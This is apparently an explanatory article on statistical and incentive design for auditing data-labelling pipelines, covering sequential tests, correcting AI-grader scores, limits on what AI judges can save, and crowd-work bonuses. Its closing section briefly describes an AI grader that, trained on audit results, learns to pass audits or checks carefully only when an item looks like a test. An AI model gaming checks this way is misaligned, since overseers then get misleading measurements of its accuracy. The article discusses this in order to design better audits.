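The sequential plan greatly reduced the checking needed on CoNLL 2003 because the error rate was more than twice the unacceptable level, which soon became obvious. IMDB's error rate lay between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, so the plan took much longer and its results were inconclusive.

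### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Abraham Wald published the method behind sequential plans in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The method suits an owner who suspects one labeller and wants to use as few expert judgements as possible.

Suppose the owner suspects that a labeller in the example pipeline is guessing on half the items. A careful labeller gets 1 in 30 items wrong (3.3%), while a half-guesser gets 26.7% wrong. A wrong label is eight times as likely from a half-guesser as from a careful labeller, and a right label is 0.76 times as likely (73.3% against 96.7%).

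The owner starts with a ratio of 1 and picks the labeller's finished work at random, one label at a time. Each wrong label multiplies the ratio by 8, and each right one multiplies it by 0.76. If the owner will accept a 1% risk of accusing a careful labeller and a 5% risk of clearing a half-guesser, Wald's limits are

upper limit = (1 − 0.05) / 0.01 = 95

lower limit = 0.05 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.05.

The owner stops and concludes that the labeller is guessing when the ratio reaches 95, or clears the labeller when it falls to 0.05. One case might go like this:

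| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Ratio | 0.76 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 28 | 21 | 170 |

The test ends after seven checks and classifies the labeller as guessing. If the first 11 labels had all been right, it would have cleared the labeller at that point. The test takes about 15 checks on average for a careful labeller and 14 for a half-guesser, while a fixed sample with the same limits on both risks needs 32. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer checks on average in either case.

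A labeller who guesses on a quarter of the items fits neither description, so the ratio can stay between the limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping once the number of checks reaches the size of the fixed sample, here 32, and applying that sample's rule, which is to accuse anyone with five or more wrong labels.

The owner also has to start with fresh, randomly chosen labels. Counting the labels that first aroused suspicion would bias the test against the labeller, because the owner noticed them for looking bad. A high ratio, like a low score on gold questions, shows that the labeller makes too many mistakes, but not why.

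### Checking suspicious work first

With random checks, experts spend most of their time on good labels. An owner who wants to find and correct as many bad labels as possible should check suspicious work more often. In *The optimal design of quality control samples to detect interviewer cheating*, Biemer and Stokes (1989) designed samples of survey interviews to maximise the chance of detecting falsification for a fixed cost. In the study with 205 confirmed cases, new interviewers falsified more often, which would be a reason to check them more.

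Targeted checks give a misleading rate of bad items if the owner simply counts the results. One group checked a non-random sample of TACRED and put the error rate at around 50%, about twice what a later inspection of the full dataset found.

The owner can correct for uneven sampling if every label has a known chance of selection. Suppose labellers finished 10,000 of the pipeline's 100,000 labels suspiciously fast, and 4,000 of these are bad. The other 90,000 include another 4,000 bad labels. The owner checks 500 labels from each group.

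| Group | Labels | Checks | Bad labels found, on average | Labels each check stands for | Estimated bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Other | 90,000 | 500 | 22 | 180 | 4,000 |

Counting the bad labels among those checked would give a bad rate of 22%. Weighting each bad label by the number of labels it represents gives the correct rate of 8%. The margin of error is 1.7 points, the same as for 1,000 random checks, but random checks would have found only about 80 bad labels instead of 222. The suspicious group could also be the labels that an AI grader flagged, though other ways of using AI grades can save more human checks.

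If the owner checked only the fast labels, the other group would never be selected, and no weighting could correct for that. The 4,000 bad labels in that group would stay in the dataset, and any labeller who learned the rule could avoid checks by waiting before clicking. GAO advises that the people being audited should have no idea which items the auditors will select. The chance of a check needed to discourage shirking depends on pay as well as statistics.

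The chance of checking ordinary work shouldn't be tiny either. If the owner had used 950 checks on the fast labels and 50 on the rest, each of those 50 would stand for 1,800 labels, and one more bad label among them would raise the estimated bad rate by 1.8 percentage points.

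## How far can AI grades stretch a small human audit?

In the example pipeline, the AI grader checks all 100,000 labels and the expert panel checks 250. In a two-stage design, the experts judge a random sample of the items the AI scored, and the owner uses the differences between the experts' and the AI's verdicts to correct the AI's overall score. The best version of this design narrows the pipeline's margin of error on the share of good labels from 3.4 percentage points to 2.7. Experts alone would need about 380 checks to reach the same precision.

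### Correcting the AI grader's pass rate

Suppose an AI grader passes a share p of a batch, and θ is the true share of good items. Let q1 be the share of good items that the grader accepts and q0 the share of bad items that it rejects. The items that pass are good ones it rightly accepted and bad ones it wrongly accepted, so

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a correction formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

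θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

If the grader passes 80% of the batch, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the true share of good items is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. To check this, suppose 500 of 600 items are good. The grader passes 450 of the good items and 30 of the 100 bad ones, 480 in total, or 80%.

The raw score is only three points off because the two kinds of error nearly cancel in this batch. In a batch where only half the items were good, the same grader would pass 60%, which is ten points too high. The two batches differ in quality by 33 points, but their raw scores differ by only 20. If q0 and q1 add up to 1, the formula breaks down because the grader passes good and bad items at the same rate, so its score doesn't measure the batch's quality.

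### Uncertain error rates widen the interval

The owner has to estimate q0 and q1 from items that experts have also judged, and small errors in these estimates can substantially change the estimated share of good items. The same 80% pass rate would mean that 91% of the items were good if q1 were really 0.85, but 77% if it were 0.95.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is

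[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m₀ + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m₁] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of items the AI graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good items used to estimate its error rates. With 1,000 AI grades and 100 expert-judged items of each kind, the estimate of 83% has a margin of error of 9.5 points. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 77.5% to 82.5% and miss the true value. Extra AI grades shrink only the first term, so even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 8.5 points.

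Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 values of the true share. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except at the few values where the errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also give an example in which about 200 expert labels produce an interval 10 points wide. This case is favourable because the grader passes 30% of the batch, the same share it would pass if every item were bad. An equally narrow interval for the batch with an 80% pass rate would take about 580 expert labels.

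### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need the two error rates. It measures the AI's net error directly:

estimate = average AI score + average of (human score − AI score) on the audited items.

In the example pipeline, the AI grader passes 89.8% of the labels. Suppose the experts accept 230 of their 250 labels. The grader accepted 225 of the same labels, because it flagged 11 good ones and passed six bad ones. The experts' total is higher by five, or 2% of 250, so the estimate is 91.8%. The 95% interval is

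estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_f²/N),

where σ_d² is the variance of the differences on the n audited items, and σ_f² is the variance of the AI scores on the other N.

This works even with a poor grader, because in a random sample the average difference between expert and AI grades cancels the grader's bias, whatever its size or direction. If the grader passed everything, the average AI score would be 100% and the average difference about −8 points, giving the correct 92%. If it graded by coin toss, the figures would be 50% and +42 points. The estimate would still be right on average, but its margin of error would be 7.1 points, twice that of using the expert grades alone.

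Later versions avoid this loss by giving the AI grades less weight when they match the experts' verdicts poorly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with the best weight, the combined estimate is never less precise than the experts' labels alone. But the owner has to estimate that weight too, and the estimate is unreliable with very few labels.

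The methods can give quite different precision. Suppose experts judge 200 random items from the batch with the 80% pass rate, and the AI grades a very large number.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 5.2 points |
| Correction formula | 7.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 4.3 points |

The correction formula does worst because it uses the expert labels only to measure the grader's accuracy, not as direct evidence about the batch. However, it also works when the share of good items differs between the audit and the batch. Suppose half the batch is good, but the expert labels come from an older batch that was only a quarter good. Prediction-powered inference would then give 40%, while the correction formula would still give 50% on average. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in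 simulations.

An owner could therefore take q0 and q1 from a planted-error test, in which half the items are bad by design. This works only if the grader catches real errors as often as planted ones, which is doubtful. The error rates may also differ between kinds of items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into the estimate and, in an extension, lets them vary across groups of outputs.

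### How many expert checks can AI grades replace?

The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts', which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human reviews that a study would need without AI grades. As the number of AI grades grows, the number of human reviews needed for the same precision falls towards

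n* × (1 − ρ²).

For example, if a study would need 200 human reviews without AI grades and ρ² is 0.7, adding 2,000 AI grades reduces the number of reviews needed to 65. No number of AI grades could reduce it below 60. If ρ² is only 0.1, a study that would need 100 reviews still needs 92 with 400 AI grades. In the example pipeline, ρ² is about 0.34, so the panel could match the precision of 250 ordinary checks with about 165.

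The owner usually has to guess ρ² from a small pilot study, and if the guess is too high, the audit will be less precise than planned. For example, if the owner plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI grades will be only as precise as about 106 human reviews, instead of the planned 200.

Experts can also review more of the items that the AI grades badly. One of Kim's examples has two groups of 500 items, with ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The design with the fewest reviews audits 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Auditing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, so the reduction is small. The largest reduction in the cases Kim tried was 12.9%.

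In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues ask how many human annotations it takes to measure the AI grader's own performance. According to Kim, they derive a bound on the number needed to estimate the grader's agreement with people, and find that choosing varied items by clustering reduces the error.

### When is it better to check directly?

Instead of using expert labels to calibrate an AI grader, an auditor could use them to estimate the share of good items directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula beats this simpler approach. For the formula to do better, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad items has to be right about 85% of the time even in the best case, where half the items are good. In a batch that is 92% good, like the example pipeline's, it has to be right 94% of the time.

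None of the seven AI judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs on each set. On MMLU-Pro, which uses text questions, calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct checking in only six pairs. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, calibration saved no labels for any pair.

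An AI judge can be highly accurate and still not reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as checking those answers directly. Because GPT-5.5 gets most questions right, a judge can score well by accepting most answers, even if it can't tell good ones from bad.

AI grades also cost money. In the best of the six pairs, using the judge saved money overall only if a human label cost more than about $0.09. In the worst, a label had to cost more than $21.55. The true thresholds are higher, because these figures leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's error rate.

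Both comparisons use the correction formula, so they understate how useful AI grades can be. An owner with a random audit sample could avoid the formula's loss of precision by using prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The comparisons still show that an owner shouldn't spend a small expert budget solely on calibrating a grader.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the model's stated confidence could improve direct checks. They sorted GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers into groups by confidence, then checked a random sample from each. With 200 checks spread in proportion to group size, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, about what 250 random checks would achieve. Checking the same number from every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups. The method works even when the model is overconfident, because the confidence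 figures are used only to sort the answers.

### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want AI judges for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much human work AI judges can save in this situation. Suppose a share b of the new model's answers is good, and the judge agrees with the trusted labels on at least half the answers but no more than a share b. Then ρ² is at most 0.5. Since AI grades multiply the value of each trusted label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), they can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many answers the AI grades.

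For example, suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good and the judge is wrong about 100 answers. It might pass every answer, including the 100 bad ones, which would make its verdicts useless. At best, it catches all 100 bad answers but also flags 100 good ones, so half its flags are false. Even then, each trusted label is worth only 1.8 labels without the judge.

The proof applies to yes-or-no verdicts, unbiased estimates and audits in which every item is equally likely to be chosen. For judges that give probabilities instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit is higher if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of each trusted label by up to 2/ε, so one that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle multiply it by eight.

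Measured gains were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of trusted labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the gain was sometimes close to twofold but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below twofold when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

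An AI grader can agree closely with experts without reducing the number of expert labels an audit needs. In the example pipeline, a grader that passed every label would agree with the experts 92% of the time but wouldn't reduce that number at all. Agreement is also a poor guide to whether raw AI scores rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

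The 2026 papers don't overturn the limit. Kim's reduction from 200 reviews to 65 assumes a ρ² of 0.7, which for yes-or-no verdicts requires a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges. The theorem doesn't cover audits that check some items more often than others, but when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately from different groups, adding the judge rarely gave more than a twofold gain at the frontier.

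The limit doesn't apply to some grading, because checking an answer is much easier than producing it. An AI grader may also be far more accurate than the labellers it checks. In the example pipeline, the grader is only slightly more accurate. It agrees with the experts on 93% of labels, while 92% of the labels are good. This raises the limit to about 2.3, but the actual gain is only 1.5.

### Audits that can stop at any time

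An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the owner fixed the number of checks in advance. If the owner reviews the results after every check and stops once they look good enough, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a new interval after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value.

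*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence sequences with AI grades. AI judges score each item as it arrives, and the system sets the item's chance of a human audit. The chance is higher when earlier audits suggest the human verdict is hard to predict, but it never falls to zero. The system then decides at random, using that chance, whether to audit the item, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

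The intervals come from imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true share, a bettor starts with $1 and bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out every value whose bettor has reached $20, and the interval spans the remaining values.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated items with three simulated judges. In one test, they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. In another, all three judges misread the same items, about 8% of the total. The intervals kept their 95% guarantee in both tests, and the method still needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement alone can be badly wrong when judges share errors. Here the guarantee comes from the random human audits,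 so correlated errors only make the audits less efficient.

Auditing items more often when the AI graders disagreed worked markedly worse than auditing every item with the same probability, so disagreement is a doubtful guide to where human checks are most useful. The learned rule for choosing items needed about 10% fewer labels than equal-probability auditing.

Gao and colleagues estimated how often an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with users' choices on Chatbot Arena (about 62% of the time). Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method that also allowed stopping at any time. An owner who instead fixed the sample size in advance would need only about 360 random human labels for an interval of the same width, without any AI grades.

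### Random samples and careful labels

Prediction-powered inference can give absurd results if the audited items aren't a random sample. Suppose the experts in the example pipeline checked only labels that the AI grader had flagged. About 45% of those labels are good, so the average human-minus-AI difference would be 45 points. Adding that to the grader's pass rate of 89.8% would give an estimate that 135% of labels are good. Random sampling can favor some items over others if the results are weighted correctly. The correction formula can use a non-random sample, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on it as on the whole batch.

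The human labels also have to be right. If the experts missed 40% of bad labels, they would estimate the pipeline's bad rate at 4.8% instead of 8%, and adding AI grades would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for human errors when the error rates are known, but measuring those rates requires labels more reliable than the experts' own.

An auditor who copies the AI's verdicts does even more damage. Every human-minus-AI difference would be zero, so the AI grader would appear perfect, and prediction-powered inference would return the grader's raw score of 89.8% with a margin of error of only 0.2 points. The true figure of 92% would be far outside that interval.

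## What audit rate and bonus make careful work pay?

An expert who copies the AI grader's verdicts, or a labeller who tosses a coin, saves time and earns the same fee as someone who reads the answers. Audits can discourage both shortcuts if the average loss from failed checks is greater than the value of the time saved.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the owner checks each label with probability p, the audit rate, and takes B dollars off the labeller's bonus for each label that fails the check. Careful work gives the right answer with probability q, and careless work with probability g. Careful work takes extra effort, worth c dollars per label to the labeller.

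A careful labeller loses pB(1 − q) per label on average, and a careless one loses pB(1 − g). Carelessness therefore costs an extra pB(q − g) and saves c, so careful work pays when

p × B × (q − g) ≥ c.

For example, suppose c is $0.20, B is $10 and q is 0.9. If the careless labeller tosses a coin, g is 0.5, and the owner must check at least 0.20 / (10 × 0.4) = 5% of labels. If the labeller pastes everything into a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, the accuracy gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 5, and the required rate rises to 40%. The last column of the table shows the deduction needed at the example pipeline's audit rate of 0.25%.

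| Shortcut | Accuracy | Audit rate needed if B is $10 | B needed if the audit rate is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 5% | $200 |
| Picking the longer answer | 60% | 6.7% | $267 |
| Asking a chatbot | 85% | 40% | $1,600 |
| Asking a better chatbot | 88% | 100% | $4,000 |

Once the chatbot is as accurate as the labeller, no audit rate or bonus can make careful work pay, because the labeller's own answers are no more likely to pass the checks than the chatbot's.

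Mistakes by the auditor also weaken the incentive. With a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − m − f. The pipeline's AI grader has a 30% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, so the factor is 0.65. But the AI grader checks every label, so a deduction of only $0.77 per flagged label would deter coin-tossing. The deduction would not deter a labeller who got answers from the same model that does the grading, because the grader would nearly always agree with them.

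### Why not check rarely and punish harshly?

Raising B and checking less seems like a cheap way to meet the condition. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) traces this idea to economic theories of crime from the 1960s and 1970s, and points out that real firms instead spend a lot on monitoring and rarely impose extreme penalties.

One reason is that an owner can't take back more than a labeller has earned. In the first row of the table, a labeller with 1,000 comparisons is checked about 50 times. A careful labeller fails five checks and loses $50, while a coin-tosser fails 25 and loses $250. The $200 difference equals the value of the effort the coin-tosser saves. If the owner holds back only $100 of each labeller's pay, the coin-tosser loses $100, about $50 more than the careful labeller, and still saves $200 of effort.

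Careful labellers also face deductions for honest mistakes. When the owner sets p and B just high enough, these deductions average c(1 − q)/(q − g) per label, whatever the combination of p and B. This is $0.05 per label if the shortcut is a coin toss, but $0.40 if it is the 85%-accurate chatbot, which is twice the value of the effort. The owner has to add this amount to the basic pay, or careful people will lose money by taking the job.

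Rare audits make the deductions less predictable. With a 5% audit rate and B at $10, a careful labeller loses $50 on average over 1,000 comparisons, and usually between $30 and $70. With a 0.25% rate and B at $200, the average loss is still $50, but 78% of careful labellers lose nothing and the other 22% lose at least $200. People who dislike risk will want more pay for the second arrangement.

### A call centre that hid its audits

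Labellers can respond only to the audit rate they perceive. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that a charity fundraising company with 16 call centres ran on its own staff. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analysed it in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*.

Employees earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges, and the company paid it before the donations arrived, so employees could profit by inventing pledges. To discourage this, the company phoned a share of the supposed donors and deducted any pledge it found to be bad. Employees with unusually many suspicious pledges could eventually lose their jobs. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few would be enough.

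Over about 60 weeks, the company cut the call-back rate at all 16 sites from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. It then cut the rate to 5% at 12 sites. At the other four, it raised the true rate to 25% but reported only a random sample of the results, which made the rate look much lower. Neither the employees nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

| Site | Visible rate, weeks 60–67 | Visible rate, weeks 68–74 | Employees surveyed | Employees with more suspicious calls in week 62 than in week 61 |
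|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 40 | 4 |
| B | 5% | 2% | 50 | 11 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 27 | 9 |
| D | 0% | 10% | 39 | 16 |

A call counted as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the supposed donor denied making a pledge or had only wanted information. Calls to donors who had changed their minds did not count. Suspicious calls averaged about two per 100 verified pledges. There were about three more per 100 after a week with a visible rate of zero than after a week with a visible rate of 25%. Visible rates between 2% and 15% had smaller effects, which did not rise steadily as the rate fell.

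Many employees did not respond to the drop in the visible rate. In week 62, the first in which staff at site D could have noticed that no bad calls were coming back, 23 of the 39 employees surveyed there made no more suspicious calls than the week before. But the survey counts are weaker evidence than the comparison across all sites and weeks, because surveyed employees' suspicious calls rose by 65% at site C, where the visible rate had not changed, and by 53% at site D.

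Among employees with a poor opinion of the company, each suspicious call that went unreported in week 61 was followed by 1.6 suspicious calls in week 62, compared with 0.9 among the others. The figure was also higher for employees who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job (1.3) than for those who thought it would be easy (0.7). This is not quite what economic theory would suggest, because people who expect trouble finding an equivalent job should have been more cautious. These figures reflect habit as well as reaction, because someone who invents pledges one week will probably do so the next week anyway.

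The deterrence condition also predicts much more cheating than Nagin and colleagues found. Invented pledges that were caught were only deducted, so even with 25% call-backs, an employee would keep three out of four and lose nothing on the fourth, apart from a small risk of dismissal. Yet the median employee made almost no suspicious calls. Similarly, the Prolific workers in the study of ChatGPT histories used ChatGPT on only about 1% of submissions, although researchers nearly always paid for the assisted work. An owner who assumes that everyone will cheat when it pays will probably check most people more than necessary.

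Site D had a true call-back rate of 25%, as high as the company had ever used, but its employees could see none of the results. The hidden call-backs gave the company a good estimate of cheating but did nothing to discourage it. However, the company made no deductions for the bad calls it kept secret, so the experiment changed both what employees could see and what they could lose. It can't show whether visible checks without a penalty would have worked.

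An owner can use hidden spot checks to measure quality and a smaller number of visible ones, with consequences, to encourage effort. If the owner dropped the visible checks, workers would soon notice. Nagin and colleagues estimate that, at a 10% call-back rate, an employee who invents four pledges a week has a 25% chance of hearing about no suspicious calls. If three such employees talk to each other, the chance that none of them has heard of any is only 1.6%.

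### Why more gold questions help less than expected

An owner can pay a single bonus to everyone who passes a test, instead of deducting money for each mistake. Liu and colleagues analysed contracts that give a labeller a basic wage plus a bonus for doing well enough on n gold questions. The labeller knows the rules, dislikes risk and chooses how much effort to make. The owner wants a particular level of effort, and wants the test to be predictable because labellers who might miss the bonus through bad luck will ask for more pay.

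If effort were fixed at a level safely above the pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as n grew. Liu and colleagues proved that when labellers choose their effort, the best contract of this kind can reduce the variance only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n).

Strategic labellers slow the improvement because they respond to a more accurate test by reducing their effort. If the pass mark is 85% on 100 gold questions, a labeller who is right 90% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of failing. With 400 questions, that chance falls below 0.1%, so the labeller can save effort and still be likely to pass. If each point of accuracy takes the same effort, the labeller's best choice is to let accuracy slip to about 88%, which gives about a 98% chance of passing. The owner could raise the pass mark to bring accuracy back to 90%, but the labeller would then fail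 about 2% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how fast the chance of failing falls as n grows. Let z be the distance between the labeller's expected score and the pass mark, in standard errors. A little more accuracy raises the chance of passing in proportion to √n × φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The labeller stops adding effort when this gain is no longer worth the extra work, so as n grows, φ(z) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and z grows only as fast as √(log n). The chance of failing is roughly φ(z)/z, which is proportional to 1/√(n log n).

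The theorem depends on labellers disliking risk. If they cared only about average pay, one gold question would be enough in theory, because the owner could make the bonus as large as necessary. The theorem also applies only to bonuses with a pass mark, not to separate deductions for each failed check. In the earlier example, raising the audit rate from 0.25% to 5% while lowering B from $200 to $10 cut the standard deviation of a careful labeller's losses from $100 to $22 without changing the incentive to work.

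### Paying workers to check each other

Gold questions and spot checks both need trusted answers. Bohren and Kravitz studied what an owner can do without them. The owner gives some items to a second worker and withholds pay if the two answers differ.

The paper's example is an auction site that pays people to flag obscene images. Looking at an image takes effort worth $0.02 and always reveals the right answer. Because 95% of images are acceptable, someone who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time. The site can refuse to pay workers but can't fine them.

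If the site sends out one image at a time, its cheapest option is to give every image to two people. A worker who doesn't look at the images risks losing the fee on only one in 20. Looking takes $0.02 worth of effort per image, so the fee has to be at least $0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40. The site pays both workers, so each image costs it at least $0.80.

Bundling makes this much cheaper. If the site sends images in tens and pays nothing for a bundle when any answer differs, a worker who doesn't look risks losing ten fees, and the cost falls to just under $0.10 per image. Bundling increases B in the deterrence condition without requiring fines.

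In general, if the site sends a share s of the images to a second worker, a share π of images is acceptable and each bundle contains J images, the lowest fee per image that makes looking worthwhile is

w = c / (1 − [(1 − s + 2sπ) / (1 + s)]ᴶ).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a worker who approves an image without looking avoids a mismatch. The total cost per image is (1 + s) × w, because each duplicated image incurs two fees. For bundles of ten, it is cheapest to duplicate about 80% of the images. For bundles of 100, duplicating about 28% is enough, and the cost per image falls to 2.9 cents, not far above the two cents that the effort is worth.

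Bohren and Kravitz also argue that overlapping assignments are more efficient than gold questions. Suppose two workers each label 100 items, and the site checks ten of each worker's answers. With gold questions, the site already knows the answers to 20 of the items, so it gets 180 new answers. If both workers label the same ten items instead, and the site compares their answers, it gets answers to 190 different items for the same pay. In their model, having ordinary workers check each other also costs less than appointing separate checkers.

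The scheme needs a lot of adjustment for feedback pipelines, where careful people make mistakes. Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons, so they would agree on all ten in a bundle only 14% of the time. Bohren and Kravitz accept that the strict rule fails in this case. In their extended model, the best response is to keep bundles large but duplicate fewer items, so that the site finds fewer mismatches.

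A more serious weakness is that if everyone approves every image without looking, all the answers match and the site pays everyone. The calculation assumes that the other workers are doing their jobs. (Peer prediction is an attempt to make agreement of this kind less profitable.)

Workers also have to trust the site. It could save money by comparing very few answers and paying only the workers whose answers it compared, with a large payment for each. But it would then have a reason to hide comparisons and keep the money. *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing* (2016), a later version of Bohren and Kravitz's paper, shows that the best audit rate depends on whether the site can do this. If it has to reveal every comparison, it can check as rarely as it likes. If it can hide comparisons, it also has to pay workers whose answers it didn't compare,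 and the cheapest audit rate is well above zero.

### Do bonuses improve crowd work?

Early experiments on Mechanical Turk were discouraging. Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than anyone else. However, paying for a completed set of work produced better results for less money than paying for each piece. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes, four of which tied a bonus to performance, and found little difference in quality, though the bonus was only three cents on top of a 30-cent fee.

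A later experiment helps explain these results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 people $0.50 each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. People offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than people offered none. Another group received the extra $1 unconditionally and did just as well, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

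Ho and colleagues suspected that an unconditional payment improved the work because workers treat all pay as conditional, since a dissatisfied client can reject their work. They told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee the basic fee. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors. The fear of losing 50 cents and a good approval rating therefore improved the work about as much as the $1 bonus did, even though nobody had announced an audit.

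In follow-up experiments, a five-cent bonus did little, and each extra dollar led people to find about 1.4 more errors. Targets of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, while a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. A target of five errors worked much worse than a target of 25%, although there were 20 errors, so both targets required finding five. The workers didn't know how many errors there were, so those with the percentage target may have aimed higher to be safe.

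Very large bonuses may add little beyond what smaller ones do. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun tested bonuses of four to 32 cents on a one-cent task. They found that the size of the bonus alone made no difference to quality or effort, but changing it between one task and the next did. Every group was offered a bonus of at least four times the basic fee, so the experiment can't show whether bonuses helped.

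Whether a bonus improves work also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues found that a $1 bonus improved people's scores at spotting differences between images, and did so more than an unconditional $1. It made no clear difference to transcribing handwriting, where people without a bonus already got 95% of the words right, or heavily accented speech, where they got 75%. On a proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found, but people who spent longer on the two transcription tasks did no better. In terms of the deterrence condition, q − g was close to zero on those two tasks for the extra effort a bonus might prompt. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at a fixed fee and comparing time with quality before paying for performance.

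The gains were modest even on the tasks that suited bonuses. Finding 1.3 more errors out of 20 cost an extra $0.47 per worker, almost as much as the basic fee. Workers also did these short jobs only once, for clients they would probably never deal with again, so the results are only a rough guide to how professional labellers on long contracts would respond.

### What changes for an AI grader?

A deployed AI grader earns no wages, and failing checks doesn't change its weights, so the deterrence condition doesn't determine how often to audit it. The owner needs only enough checks to measure its error rates, and can keep all of them hidden. Telling the model in its instructions that an auditor will check its work might change its verdicts, but the effect would be the same whether or not anyone ran the audit.

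Audits improve an AI grader only if someone acts on the results, by rewriting its instructions, replacing it or training it further. If the owner chooses a replacement by testing several graders and picking the top scorer, luck can inflate the winning score. For example, if 20 equally good graders each have an 80% chance of catching any given error, the best score on 100 planted errors will be about 87. The owner should therefore test the winner again on new errors before relying on its score.

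A similar deterrence condition applies when a developer trains a grader. Suppose the developer audits a share p of the grader's verdicts, gives a reward B for each one that passes, and applies a penalty c for the extra reasoning that checking the evidence takes, to save computing costs. Training then favours checking the evidence only when p × B × (q − g) is greater than c. If a quick guess is right nearly as often as a careful check, q − g is small, and training can teach the grader to guess.

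Training on audit results can also teach the grader to pass audits without making it better at grading. Suppose a grader catches half of all errors, planted or real. After training on planted errors, it might catch 95% of new ones made the same way but only 55% of real ones. An audit that used those planted errors would measure a miss rate of 5%, when the miss rate on real errors was 45%. The grader might have learned the style of the planted errors, or learned to check carefully only when an item looks like a test.

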